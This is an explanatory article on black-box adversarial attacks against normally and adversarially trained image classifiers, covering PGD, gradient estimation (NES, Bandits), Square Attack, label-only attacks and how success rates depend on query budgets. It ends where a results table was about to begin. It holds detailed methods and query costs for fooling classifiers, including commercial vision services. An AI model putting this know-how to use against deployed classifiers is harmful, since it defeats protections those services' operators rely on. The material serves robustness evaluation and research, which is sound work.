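# Black-box attacks on adversarially trained models: how success grows with the query budget, and how it is reported

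## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and attacks that see only outputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a change to the pixels that a person may not notice.

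Adversarial training is a widely used defence in which a network trains on adversarial examples instead of clean images. This makes the network harder to fool, though far from impossible. A black-box attack needs only the network's outputs. Many commercial classifiers accept images over the internet and return an answer, so an attacker can keep submitting altered images until the classifier gets one wrong. The more attempts the attack gets, the more often it succeeds. Researchers publish success rates and attempt counts to rank attacks and defences, and they often compare a figure for a normally trained model with one for an adversarially trained model. Readers need a few definitions to interpret that comparison correctly.

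### How small is small

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose the network gives it the correct class $y$. If $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use is typical: $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d .$$

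The first condition requires some wrong class to get the highest score. The second limits the size of the change (the perturbation) to a radius $\epsilon$, and the third only ensures that the result is still an image.

The $p$ specifies the norm, which is the way of measuring size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the list, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and it lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels. Radii in the two norms are not comparable. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Shifting all of them by 0.031 gives a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size 0.031 and $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7.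 All radii below are $\ell_\infty$ radii.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why radii are written as fractions such as 8/255. That radius allows a change of up to eight brightness levels in either direction. Some papers write it as "8", and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes it as 0.031. If a colour value is 120, the attacker can move it anywhere from 116 to 124 at 4/255, from 112 to 128 at 8/255, and from about 107 to 133 at 0.05 (12.75 levels). The radius of 8/255 is common on CIFAR-10. Practice varies on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) follows the public leaderboard RobustBench and uses 4/255, while the papers introducing several well-known black-box attacks report results at 0.05, more than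 three times as much.

The radius has to be small enough that the true class of the picture does not change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could identify. Real attackers do not have to respect a norm, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the norm-bounded set-up is highly limited. They argue that it is still useful because a model that fails under small $\ell_p$ perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, although resisting the small ones does not guarantee that it will resist any others.

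### Projected gradient descent and the training that uses it

The standard attack for someone who has the network's weights is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct class $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image:

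1. Start from a random point within the radius around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it.
3. Project: wherever a value has left the permitted range, set it back to the nearest permitted value. Then return to step 2.

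In symbols, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The name includes "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

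Nobody can search the whole permitted region for the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The losses were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on normal ones. From these results, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

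Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on clean data. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with a worst-case version. For $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

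The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding, for each image, the permitted perturbation $\delta_i$ that gives the highest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under those perturbations. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed images as training data. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, these updates reduce the outer objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

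On CIFAR-10 they trained with a radius of 8 levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, so every weight update required seven gradient computations to prepare the images. The strength of the inner attack matters. Networks they trained against FGSM at large radii learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no permitted perturbation could cause an error. Training did not get near that point on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for a normally trained network of the same design, and its accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same attack would typically reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to close to zero, so the gain is large, but many images still have adversarial examples within the radius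 that an attacker can search for.

### What the attacker sees, and what counts as a win

PGD needs the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and all other information about the model. A black-box attacker has no access to weights or gradients, but the information that is available varies considerably. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, sorts them into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks.

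Score-based and decision-based attacks both query the model. In each query, the attacker submits one input and receives one output. The query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed per attacked image. In a score-based attack, the model returns its class scores, so the attacker can tell that a trial change has helped even when the predicted class stays the same. In a decision-based attack, the model returns only the predicted class, so nearly all trial changes look the same to the attacker until the predicted class changes.

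Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much harder an attack becomes as the attacker sees less of the model's output. They attacked a normally trained ImageNet network, Inception v3, at a radius of 0.05, and named a commercial service of the time as an example of each level of access.

| What the attacker sees | Service with similar access | Success rate | Median queries |
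|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | Clarifai's detector of explicit images | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | Google Cloud Vision (scores for several top classes) | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | Google Photos | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000, but sampling error does not explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. Clarifai charged more than $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $22 per image with full scores and about $6,500 with labels alone. Later decision-based attacks need far fewer queries than this label-only attack did, so the ratio applies only to these 2018 methods.

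Transfer attacks need far fewer queries, and may create the adversarial example without querying the target. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the result to the target in the hope that the same perturbation fools both. It often does, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. The attacker does need knowledge of the task, usually some training data, and a substitute that resembles the target in the ways that matter for transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations from two substitutes of the same architecture. Perturbations made on a normally trained copy lowered its accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while those made on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. Djilani and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the success rate of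 LGV, a leading transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when an adversarially trained model replaced the normally trained target.

These types overlap. Some attackers use queries to label training data for the substitute, and others start from a substitute's perturbation and refine it with queries. Sources also use the term "black-box" differently. The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists transferability separately from black-box evasion, while *BlackboxBench* counts transfer attacks as black-box attacks. A bare statement that a model resists "black-box attacks" is therefore not very informative, because it could refer to a million queries with full scores or to a single perturbation transferred from a poorly matched substitute.

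A success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong class, which the experimenter usually picks at random. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Athalye and colleagues preferred them on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed merely by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. A defender who wants to make a strong claim should show resistance to untargeted attacks.

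*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) tests one score-based attack on Inception v3 at a radius of 0.05, with both untargeted and targeted goals. The targeted attack, which is harder, took a median of 5,373 queries, compared with 237 for the untargeted one. Its success rate was still slightly higher, 99.9% against 98.5%, because it had a budget of 100,000 queries and the untargeted attack had only 10,000. Without the budgets, the success rates would make the targeted attack look easier.

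### When the gradients mislead

Researchers who have a model's weights still use attacks that ignore them, because a white-box attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Suppose a defender rounds all pixel values to a few coarse steps before they reach the network. Small changes to a pixel then usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD gets no direction to move in and stays near its random starting point, although a larger jump across a rounding threshold can reach an adversarial example. This problem is called gradient masking. It occurs when gradients are absent or point the wrong way, so that attacks that follow them miss adversarial examples within the radius.

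Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a major 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or numerically useless. With attacks designed to get around this, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training as Mądry's group proposed it was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients. Athalye and colleagues judged its gradients sound, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

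A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can and also has the gradients, so the white-box attack should succeed at least as often. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to run at least one gradient-free attack, one that sees only labels and one transfer attack, and to compare the results image by image. If the attacks with less information do better, something is probably wrong with the gradients, and the defence is weaker than the white-box result suggested.

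Black-box attacks can fail to reveal gradient masking. Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient by nudging the input and watching the scores, and a defence that flattens the true gradient can flatten the estimate too. Partly for this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues built their attack on random trial changes, with no gradient estimate. Randomised models, whose answers to the same input vary slightly, are difficult for gradient-free attacks in general. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the absence of the five usual warning signs, of which the best known is a black-box attack beating a white-box one, does not prove that a defence leaves its gradients unmasked.

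On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, Moon and colleagues' black-box attack fooled 48.0% of 1,000 images, while 20-step PGD fooled 47.2%. This reverses the ordering described above, but a difference of eight images is not enough to diagnose masking, especially since 20-step PGD is not the strongest white-box attack available.

The 48.0% success rate on the adversarially trained model is about half the 98.5% that the same paper reports on a normal model, but the paper does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The 98.5% comes from ImageNet photographs, with a radius of 12.75 levels and a budget of 10,000 queries, while the 48.0% comes from small CIFAR-10 images, with a radius of 8 levels and 20,000 queries. Even if these settings matched, the lower figure would not show whether the surviving images had no adversarial example within the radius or whether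 the attacker stopped too soon.

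## How query attacks search, and why adversarial training slows and limits them

Readers need to know something about how the search works to tell whether an image has no adversarial example or the attacker gave up too soon. A black-box attacker has to work out from the model's outputs whether to raise or lower each colour value. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient and follow it, as in PGD, while others test whole perturbations without it to see which ones help. They all stop as soon as the predicted class changes, so easy images need few queries and hard ones can use up the entire budget.

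### Estimating the gradient from random directions

The most obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one colour value slightly, query the model, and measure how much the loss changes. Estimating the full gradient this way takes one query per value, plus one for the unaltered image. For Inception v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) give the total in *Prior Convictions* as 268,204 queries. PGD would need that many at every step, because each step uses a new gradient.

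NES, short for natural evolution strategies, nudges all the values at once. Ilyas and colleagues used it for the attacks on Inception v3 described above. It works like this:

1. Draw a random direction $u_i$, a list of $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Query the model at two points on either side of the current image, $x + \sigma u_i$ and $x - \sigma u_i$, where $\sigma$ is small.
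3. Multiply the direction by the difference between the two losses. Do the same for $n$ directions and average the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ L(x + \sigma u_i, y) - L(x - \sigma u_i, y) \right] u_i .$$

4. Move every colour value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of $\hat{g}$, project back into the permitted range, and start again from the new image.

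For small $\sigma$, the difference in step 3 is roughly $2\sigma$ times the inner product of $u_i$ with the true gradient $g$, so directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one. Over many random draws, the average of $\hat{g}$ is $g$.

Any single estimate is very noisy, though. The cosine between $\hat{g}$ and $g$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is typically about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. With 50 directions, which take 100 queries, it is about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on Inception v3's much larger images.

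A poor estimate can still be good enough. *Prior Convictions* includes an experiment in which the attacker takes a single FGSM step at a radius of 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the colour values and a random sign for the rest. Half of the random signs are right by luck, so about 60% are right in total, against 50% for pure noise. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. (The paper describes the images only as random, so some of them may have been misclassified to begin with.)

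*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance and has far fewer queries than dimensions. In practice, attackers know that gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Because neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, an attacker can treat a tile of $k \times k$ pixels as one, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of $k^2$.

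The Bandits attack exploits both facts. (The name comes from bandit optimisation, the theory of repeated choices where the chooser sees only the result of the option they picked.) The attacker keeps a running estimate $v$ of the gradient, at tile resolution, and carries it over from one step to the next. In each round they draw a random direction $u$ and use two queries to find out whether $v$ should lean towards $u$ or away from it:

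$$v \leftarrow v + \lambda \, \frac{L(x + \beta(v + \tau u), y) - L(x + \beta(v - \tau u), y)}{\beta \tau} \, u .$$

Here $\beta$ and $\tau$ are small probe lengths and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a multiplicative version of this update keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. The image then moves one step along $v$, and the next round begins. NES instead uses a fresh batch of queries for every step and then discards the estimate. This makes NES less effective. On Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, its failure rate was 22.2%, compared with 4.6% for Bandits.

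### Searching the corners of the permitted region

Gradient estimation has several settings to tune, such as step sizes and probe lengths, and Moon and colleagues found that the results of Bandits varied considerably with them. Their Parsimonious attack does not estimate gradients. The permitted perturbations form a box with one dimension per colour value. If the loss were linear, its maximum would lie at a corner of the box, where every value has moved by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. A neural network's loss isn't linear, but when they ran white-box PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most values still ended up at one of these two extremes, so an attacker can search over signs alone.

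That still leaves $2^{3072}$ corners for a CIFAR-10 image, or about $10^{925}$, so the attacker improves one corner step by step:

1. Divide the image into blocks, separately for each colour. The blocks measure 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 × 32 on ImageNet, which gives 192 blocks in both cases. Set every block to $-\epsilon$.
2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to $+\epsilon$. Switch the best one, and continue until no switch helps.
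3. Do the same in reverse, returning blocks to $-\epsilon$ wherever that raises the loss.
4. Split every block into four, keep the signs found so far, and go back to step 2.

Measuring every block again after each switch would take many queries. Instead, the attacker sorts the blocks by their old gains and remeasures only the top one. If its new gain is still larger than the next block's old gain, the attacker switches it without testing the others.

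This shortcut is safe if switching other blocks can only shrink a block's gain, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that losses can violate it, using an example with two inputs, $\epsilon = 1$ and a loss of $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$. Raising the second input from −1 to +1 adds 0.57 to the loss when the first input is −1, and 1.43 when the first is +1. An outdated entry in the list can therefore understate a block's current gain.

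If the attacker repeats the passes until nothing changes, they reach a local optimum, where no single switch would raise the loss, although switching two blocks together still might. To save queries, Moon and colleagues made only one insertion pass and one deletion pass at each block size.

### Random squares

The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues is even simpler. The attacker tries to lower the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes negative.

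1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the perturbation in the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 2, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule, until the model gets the image wrong or the budget runs out.

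The attack makes large changes with its early squares and refines them with smaller ones. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On ImageNet the squares start at 5% of the image's area, so in a picture 224 pixels wide their side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. On CIFAR-10 they start at 30%, and their side shrinks from 18 pixels to 1.

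Convolutional networks slide small square filters across the image, and for a given number of altered pixels, a square fills the most filter positions. On a normally trained ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares, and 401 when they scattered the same number of changes over random pixels with independent signs. Starting from random noise rather than stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26. On another normally trained network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successes.

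### When the model returns only labels

A decision-based attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt came close, so many of these searches begin with an image that the model already gets wrong. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a heavily altered image and walks at random along the border between the classes, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified and moving closer to the original until the distance is below $\epsilon$. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) lists several refinements: OPT searches for the direction in which the border is nearest, Sign-OPT speeds this up by checking only whether a change of direction brings the border closer, and HopSkipJump estimates the gradient at the border. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues builds a makeshift score by adding random noise to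 the current image many times and recording how highly the model ranks the target class, so each score takes many queries. Shukla and colleagues fit a statistical model to the answers so far and use it to choose the next perturbation. Such statistical models work poorly with many unknowns, so the attack searches on a coarse grid of at most 18 × 18 cells per colour.

### A linear classifier, one sign at a time

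The effect of adversarial training on a query search is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Take a linear classifier with two classes and $d = 3072$ inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values. All the weights have the same size, $1/d$, but the attacker doesn't know their signs. If $m$ is the margin on the clean image, the margin after a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$m + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \delta_i, \qquad |w_i| = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \delta_i = \pm\epsilon .$$

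The best perturbation pushes every input against its weight and lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon$.

The attacker starts from random signs. About half of them are right, the effects roughly cancel, and the margin stays close to $m$. The attacker then flips one sign, queries the model, keeps the flip if the margin falls and reverses it if the margin rises. Either way, that sign is now correct. Half of the flips lower the margin by $2\epsilon/d$ and the other half achieve nothing, so the average progress is $\epsilon/d$ per query. Bringing the margin down to zero takes about

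$$Q \approx d \cdot \frac{m}{\epsilon}$$

queries. That comes to 614 for a margin of $0.2\epsilon$ and 2,765 for a margin of $0.9\epsilon$, give or take a few dozen for luck in the starting signs. After 3,072 queries every sign is right and there is nothing left to improve. If the clean margin was $1.1\epsilon$, it is now stuck at $0.1\epsilon$, and a million more queries won't change that.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) proves that $n$ queries are enough to recover $n$ hidden signs if each answer reveals how many signs are wrong, as the margin does here. A cleverer attacker could recover more than one sign per query, but each answer can take only 3,073 different values, so it carries less than 12 bits of information. No method can therefore guarantee finding all 3,072 signs in fewer than about 265 queries.

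Adversarial training changes the margins. For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact answer: the worst permitted perturbation lowers the margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Normal training rewards a large $m$ alone, while adversarial training rewards a large $m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Doubling all the weights doubles both terms, so what matters for the attacker is the ratio

$$r = \frac{m}{\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|} .$$

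When adversarial training raises an input's ratio from 0.2 to 0.9, the input takes 4.5 times as many queries to attack. It raises the ratio of other inputs above 1, and those have no adversarial example. An experimenter who stops at 1,000 queries would see the same failure on both kinds of input.

Some of this holds for deep networks, at least for normally trained ones. In the *Prior Convictions* experiment, a perturbation with 20% of its signs correct and the rest random fooled the network on most images. The same perturbation would lower a linear classifier's margin by $0.2\epsilon$ (with the scaling used above), which suggests that most ImageNet images behave as if their ratio were below about 0.2 at that radius. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) provides more evidence. Its attack, SimBA, is close to the search in the example. The attacker tries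 adding a small step in a random direction, and tries subtracting it if that doesn't help. On a normally trained ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class fell almost in proportion to the size of the step.

They also found that ResNet-50 is not fully linear. In a linear model, if a step has any effect, either adding or subtracting it helps the attack. In ResNet-50, one of the two helped for 98% of smooth, low-frequency patterns but only 73% of changes to a single colour value.

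The query counts in the example don't apply to real images, because the signs in a real image are not independent. If all the signs within each 4 × 4 block were the same, the attacker would face 192 unknowns instead of 3,072, and the two query counts would fall from 614 and 2,765 to 38 and 173. Nearby signs in real images match less consistently than that, but this partial agreement is why Bandits, the Parsimonious attack and Square Attack all begin with large patches.

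The sharp cut-off at a ratio of 1 doesn't apply to deep networks either. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the margin and gradient at the clean image aren't enough to determine whether an adversarial example exists. The search can also get stuck, which never happens in the linear example.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns adversarially trained networks, because the 20% experiment, the cosine of 0.9 between successive gradients and the near-linear fall in probability all come from normally trained ones. PGD ended at much lower losses on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which could be due to larger margins, smaller gradients, or gradients that change direction so quickly that steps along them achieve little. The cause matters for black-box attacks because rapidly changing gradients would hinder attacks that rely on local estimates more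 than attacks that test large changes directly. Finding the cause would require measuring the margin and the gradient on both kinds of network, at the clean image and along the path of the attack.

### The success curve

The two ways of failing can go into one formula. Let $S(Q)$ be the share of correctly classified inputs on which the attack succeeds within $Q$ queries. Plotted against $Q$, this is the success curve. Let $p$ be the attackable fraction, meaning the share of correctly classified inputs that have any adversarial example within the radius, and let $G(Q)$ be the share of those attackable inputs on which the attacker finds one within $Q$ queries. Since the attack can't succeed on the remaining inputs,

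$$S(Q) = p \times G(Q) .$$

The attackable fraction $p$ depends on the model, the inputs, the norm and the radius, but not on the attack, whereas $G$ depends on all five. The success rate at a single budget is the product of $p$ and $G$, so a low rate can come from a small $p$ or from a $G$ that grows slowly with the budget.

The linear classifier shows how easy they are to confuse. The table applies $Q \approx d \cdot m/\epsilon$ to four made-up sets of inputs that differ only in their clean margins.

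| Clean margins | $p$ | $S(307)$ | $S(614)$ | $S(1{,}536)$ | $S(3{,}072)$ | $S(30{,}000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to $0.2\epsilon$ | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to $\epsilon$ | 100% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One fifth evenly spread from 0 to $0.2\epsilon$, the rest above $\epsilon$ | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to $2\epsilon$ | 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

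If an experimenter stops at 614 queries, the success rate is 20% both for the set with margins up to $\epsilon$ and for the set in which only a fifth of the inputs are attackable. The two curves are identical up to that point. With five times the budget, the success rate reaches 100% for the first set but stays at 20% for the second.

The budget also changes how strong a defence looks. If margins range from 0 to $0.2\epsilon$ on the normally trained model and from 0 to $2\epsilon$ on the adversarially trained one, the attack succeeds ten times as often on the normal model at 307 queries, but only twice as often at 3,072. Average query counts have a similar problem when they include only successful attacks. The capped mean also includes failures, counting each at the full budget.

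Nobody knows $p$ for real models. Each success proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, so any attack's success rate is a lower bound on $p$ for the inputs tested. Moon and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 48.0% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so $p$ was at least 0.48 among their 1,000 images. At their budget of 20,000 queries, $G$ could have been anything from 0.48, if every image was attackable, to 1, if the attack succeeded on every attackable image.

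### From existence to eventual success

There is a short argument for expecting black-box attacks on adversarially trained models to do better and better as the budget grows:

1. Adversarial training leaves many correctly classified inputs with an adversarial example within the radius.
2. Whether an adversarial example exists doesn't depend on what the attacker can see.
3. A search with enough queries finds it.

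If all three premises are true, the success rate rises towards $p$, which is substantial. If $p$ is below 1, the rate doesn't reach 100%.

The first premise holds for the standard CIFAR-10 case. PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network enough to show that at least 47.5% of the images it had classified correctly were attackable. The premise is weaker in other cases, such as MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network from the same group still classified 88.13% of the MNIST test digits correctly at a radius of 0.3 under the best white-box attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues cite, so it would be a stretch to say that "many" of those images were attackable.

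The claim that success never reaches 100% also requires that some inputs have no adversarial example. Failed attacks can't prove this. The MNIST network is good circumstantial evidence, since researchers had attacked it for years with no limit on computation. But only a mathematical proof covering every permitted perturbation of an image would rule out an adversarial example that everyone had missed.

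The second premise is true almost by definition, because whether an input is an adversarial example depends on the model's prediction and the size of the change, not on the attacker. Hiding the gradient, or rounding the scores before returning them, slows the search but doesn't change $p$. The premise assumes that the attacker queries the same fixed model that the white-box evaluation used, so it doesn't cover a service that resizes images first, adds random noise or blocks suspicious accounts.

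The third premise is trivially true if the number of queries is unlimited. At a radius of 8/255, each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 whole-number levels, so an attacker who tries every permitted image will find any adversarial example among them. But there may be as many as $17^{3072}$ such images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. The premise is useful only if "enough" means a number of queries that somebody could make, and whether it then holds depends on the particular search.

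Andriushchenko and colleagues do prove a convergence result for random search, so it is worth checking whether that helps. Write $g$ for the margin as a function of the image, and suppose that the attacker makes $T$ random trial changes, keeping each one only if it lowers $g$. Let $D$ be the total fall in the margin that the search achieves on average, and let $M_T$ be the smallest value that the expected length of the gradient takes at any step of the search. Under certain assumptions,

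$$M_T \leq \frac{2D + s^2 b K}{a \, s \sqrt{T}} .$$

$K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place, $s$ sets the size of the steps, $b$ limits how large the trial changes are, and $a$ measures how well they line up with an arbitrary direction. If the margin can't fall without limit, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the queries halves the bound. A long enough search should therefore reach a point where the gradient is close to zero.

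This is much too weak to establish premise 3. A point with zero gradient is a critical point, and the model may well classify it correctly. The search could have stopped at a local minimum where the margin is still positive, while an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the permitted region.

The result also applies to a different problem from the attacker's. It assumes that the search is unconstrained, but the attacker has to stay within the radius. In the linear example, the best permitted perturbation is at a corner of the box, where the gradient is as large as everywhere else, so a theorem about vanishing gradients does not help even in the easiest case. The result also assumes that $g$ is smooth, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a very common component whose slope jumps at zero. Finally, it requires steps that get smaller as the budget grows, whereas Square Attack can change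 a colour value by the full $2\epsilon$ even late in the search.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that the squares they use violate one of the theory's assumptions. If the gradient's entries are equal in size and alternate in sign like the colours of a chessboard, a 2 × 2 square of uniform sign covers two positive and two negative entries. Their effects cancel, so to a first approximation no such square makes any progress. A version with a separate random sign for every pixel in the square satisfies the assumption, so the theory covers it, but it is slower. On the normally trained ResNet-50 it needs 153 queries on average, against 73 for the uniform squares.

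Premise 3 can fail in practice when a search is confined to a small set of patterns. Guo and colleagues ran a version of SimBA that uses mostly smooth, low-frequency patterns. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, it needed a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the version that changes single colour values. But after 60,000 queries it had still failed on about 2.5% of the images, while the single-value version had succeeded on all of them. Part of that gap may come from perturbation size, because SimBA doesn't hold both versions to the same tight radius and the single-value version made larger changes on average.

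The attack of Shukla and colleagues, which searches a coarse grid using only labels, gives a clearer case at a fixed radius. On a normally trained ResNet-50 at radius 0.05, it succeeded on 67.48% of images with a budget of 1,000 queries, and the successes took 46 queries on average. That average means at most about 9% of the successes took more than 500 queries, so the second half of the budget added at most about 6 percentage points. The success rate had nearly levelled off at around two thirds. Yet Square Attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on 1,000 images with the same type of network and the same radius, so $p$ is very close to 1.

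The lack of scores probably explains some of that shortfall, but the choice of patterns also matters. In a separate test with an $\ell_2$ limit, Shukla and colleagues varied the patterns while keeping the method, the budget and the approximate number of unknowns the same. The attack succeeded on 66.67% of images when it used low-frequency waves and on 33.33% when it used random patterns.

Less restricted searches do much better, including on adversarially trained models. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network, Moon and colleagues' local search over corners reached a slightly higher loss than white-box PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image on the adversarially trained MNIST network, with up to 20,000 queries per run, or a million per image. This lowered accuracy to 88.25%, 0.12 percentage points above the best white-box result. On a second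 MNIST network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack they cite.

SignHunter, the black-box attack from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, did not get that far, leaving the first MNIST network at 91.47% accuracy. Someone who ran only SignHunter and saw its curve flatten would have overestimated the network's robustness.

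Premise 3 therefore needs a weaker form, in which each search finds some share $c$ of the attackable inputs and then levels off. The success curve then flattens at $c \times p$, which is at most $p$ and may be well below it. Running the same attack with more queries won't reveal this gap, but a second attack that searches differently might, because any image on which only the second attack succeeds is an attackable one that the first missed.

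## What experiments on image classifiers found

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared six score-based attacks on normally trained ImageNet networks, with a radius of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. No attack failed on more than 3.4% of the images for any network. Extra queries can't add much to success rates this high, so the effect of the query budget is easier to see in experiments with more failures. Researchers have produced such failures by shrinking the radius and by attacking adversarially trained networks.

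### A normally trained network at smaller radii

Moon and colleagues repeated their untargeted test on Inception v3 at radii of 0.03 and 0.01, which allow changes of up to 7.65 and 2.55 brightness levels. They kept the budget at 10,000 queries and retuned NES and Bandits for each radius. The medians in the table cover only successful attacks.

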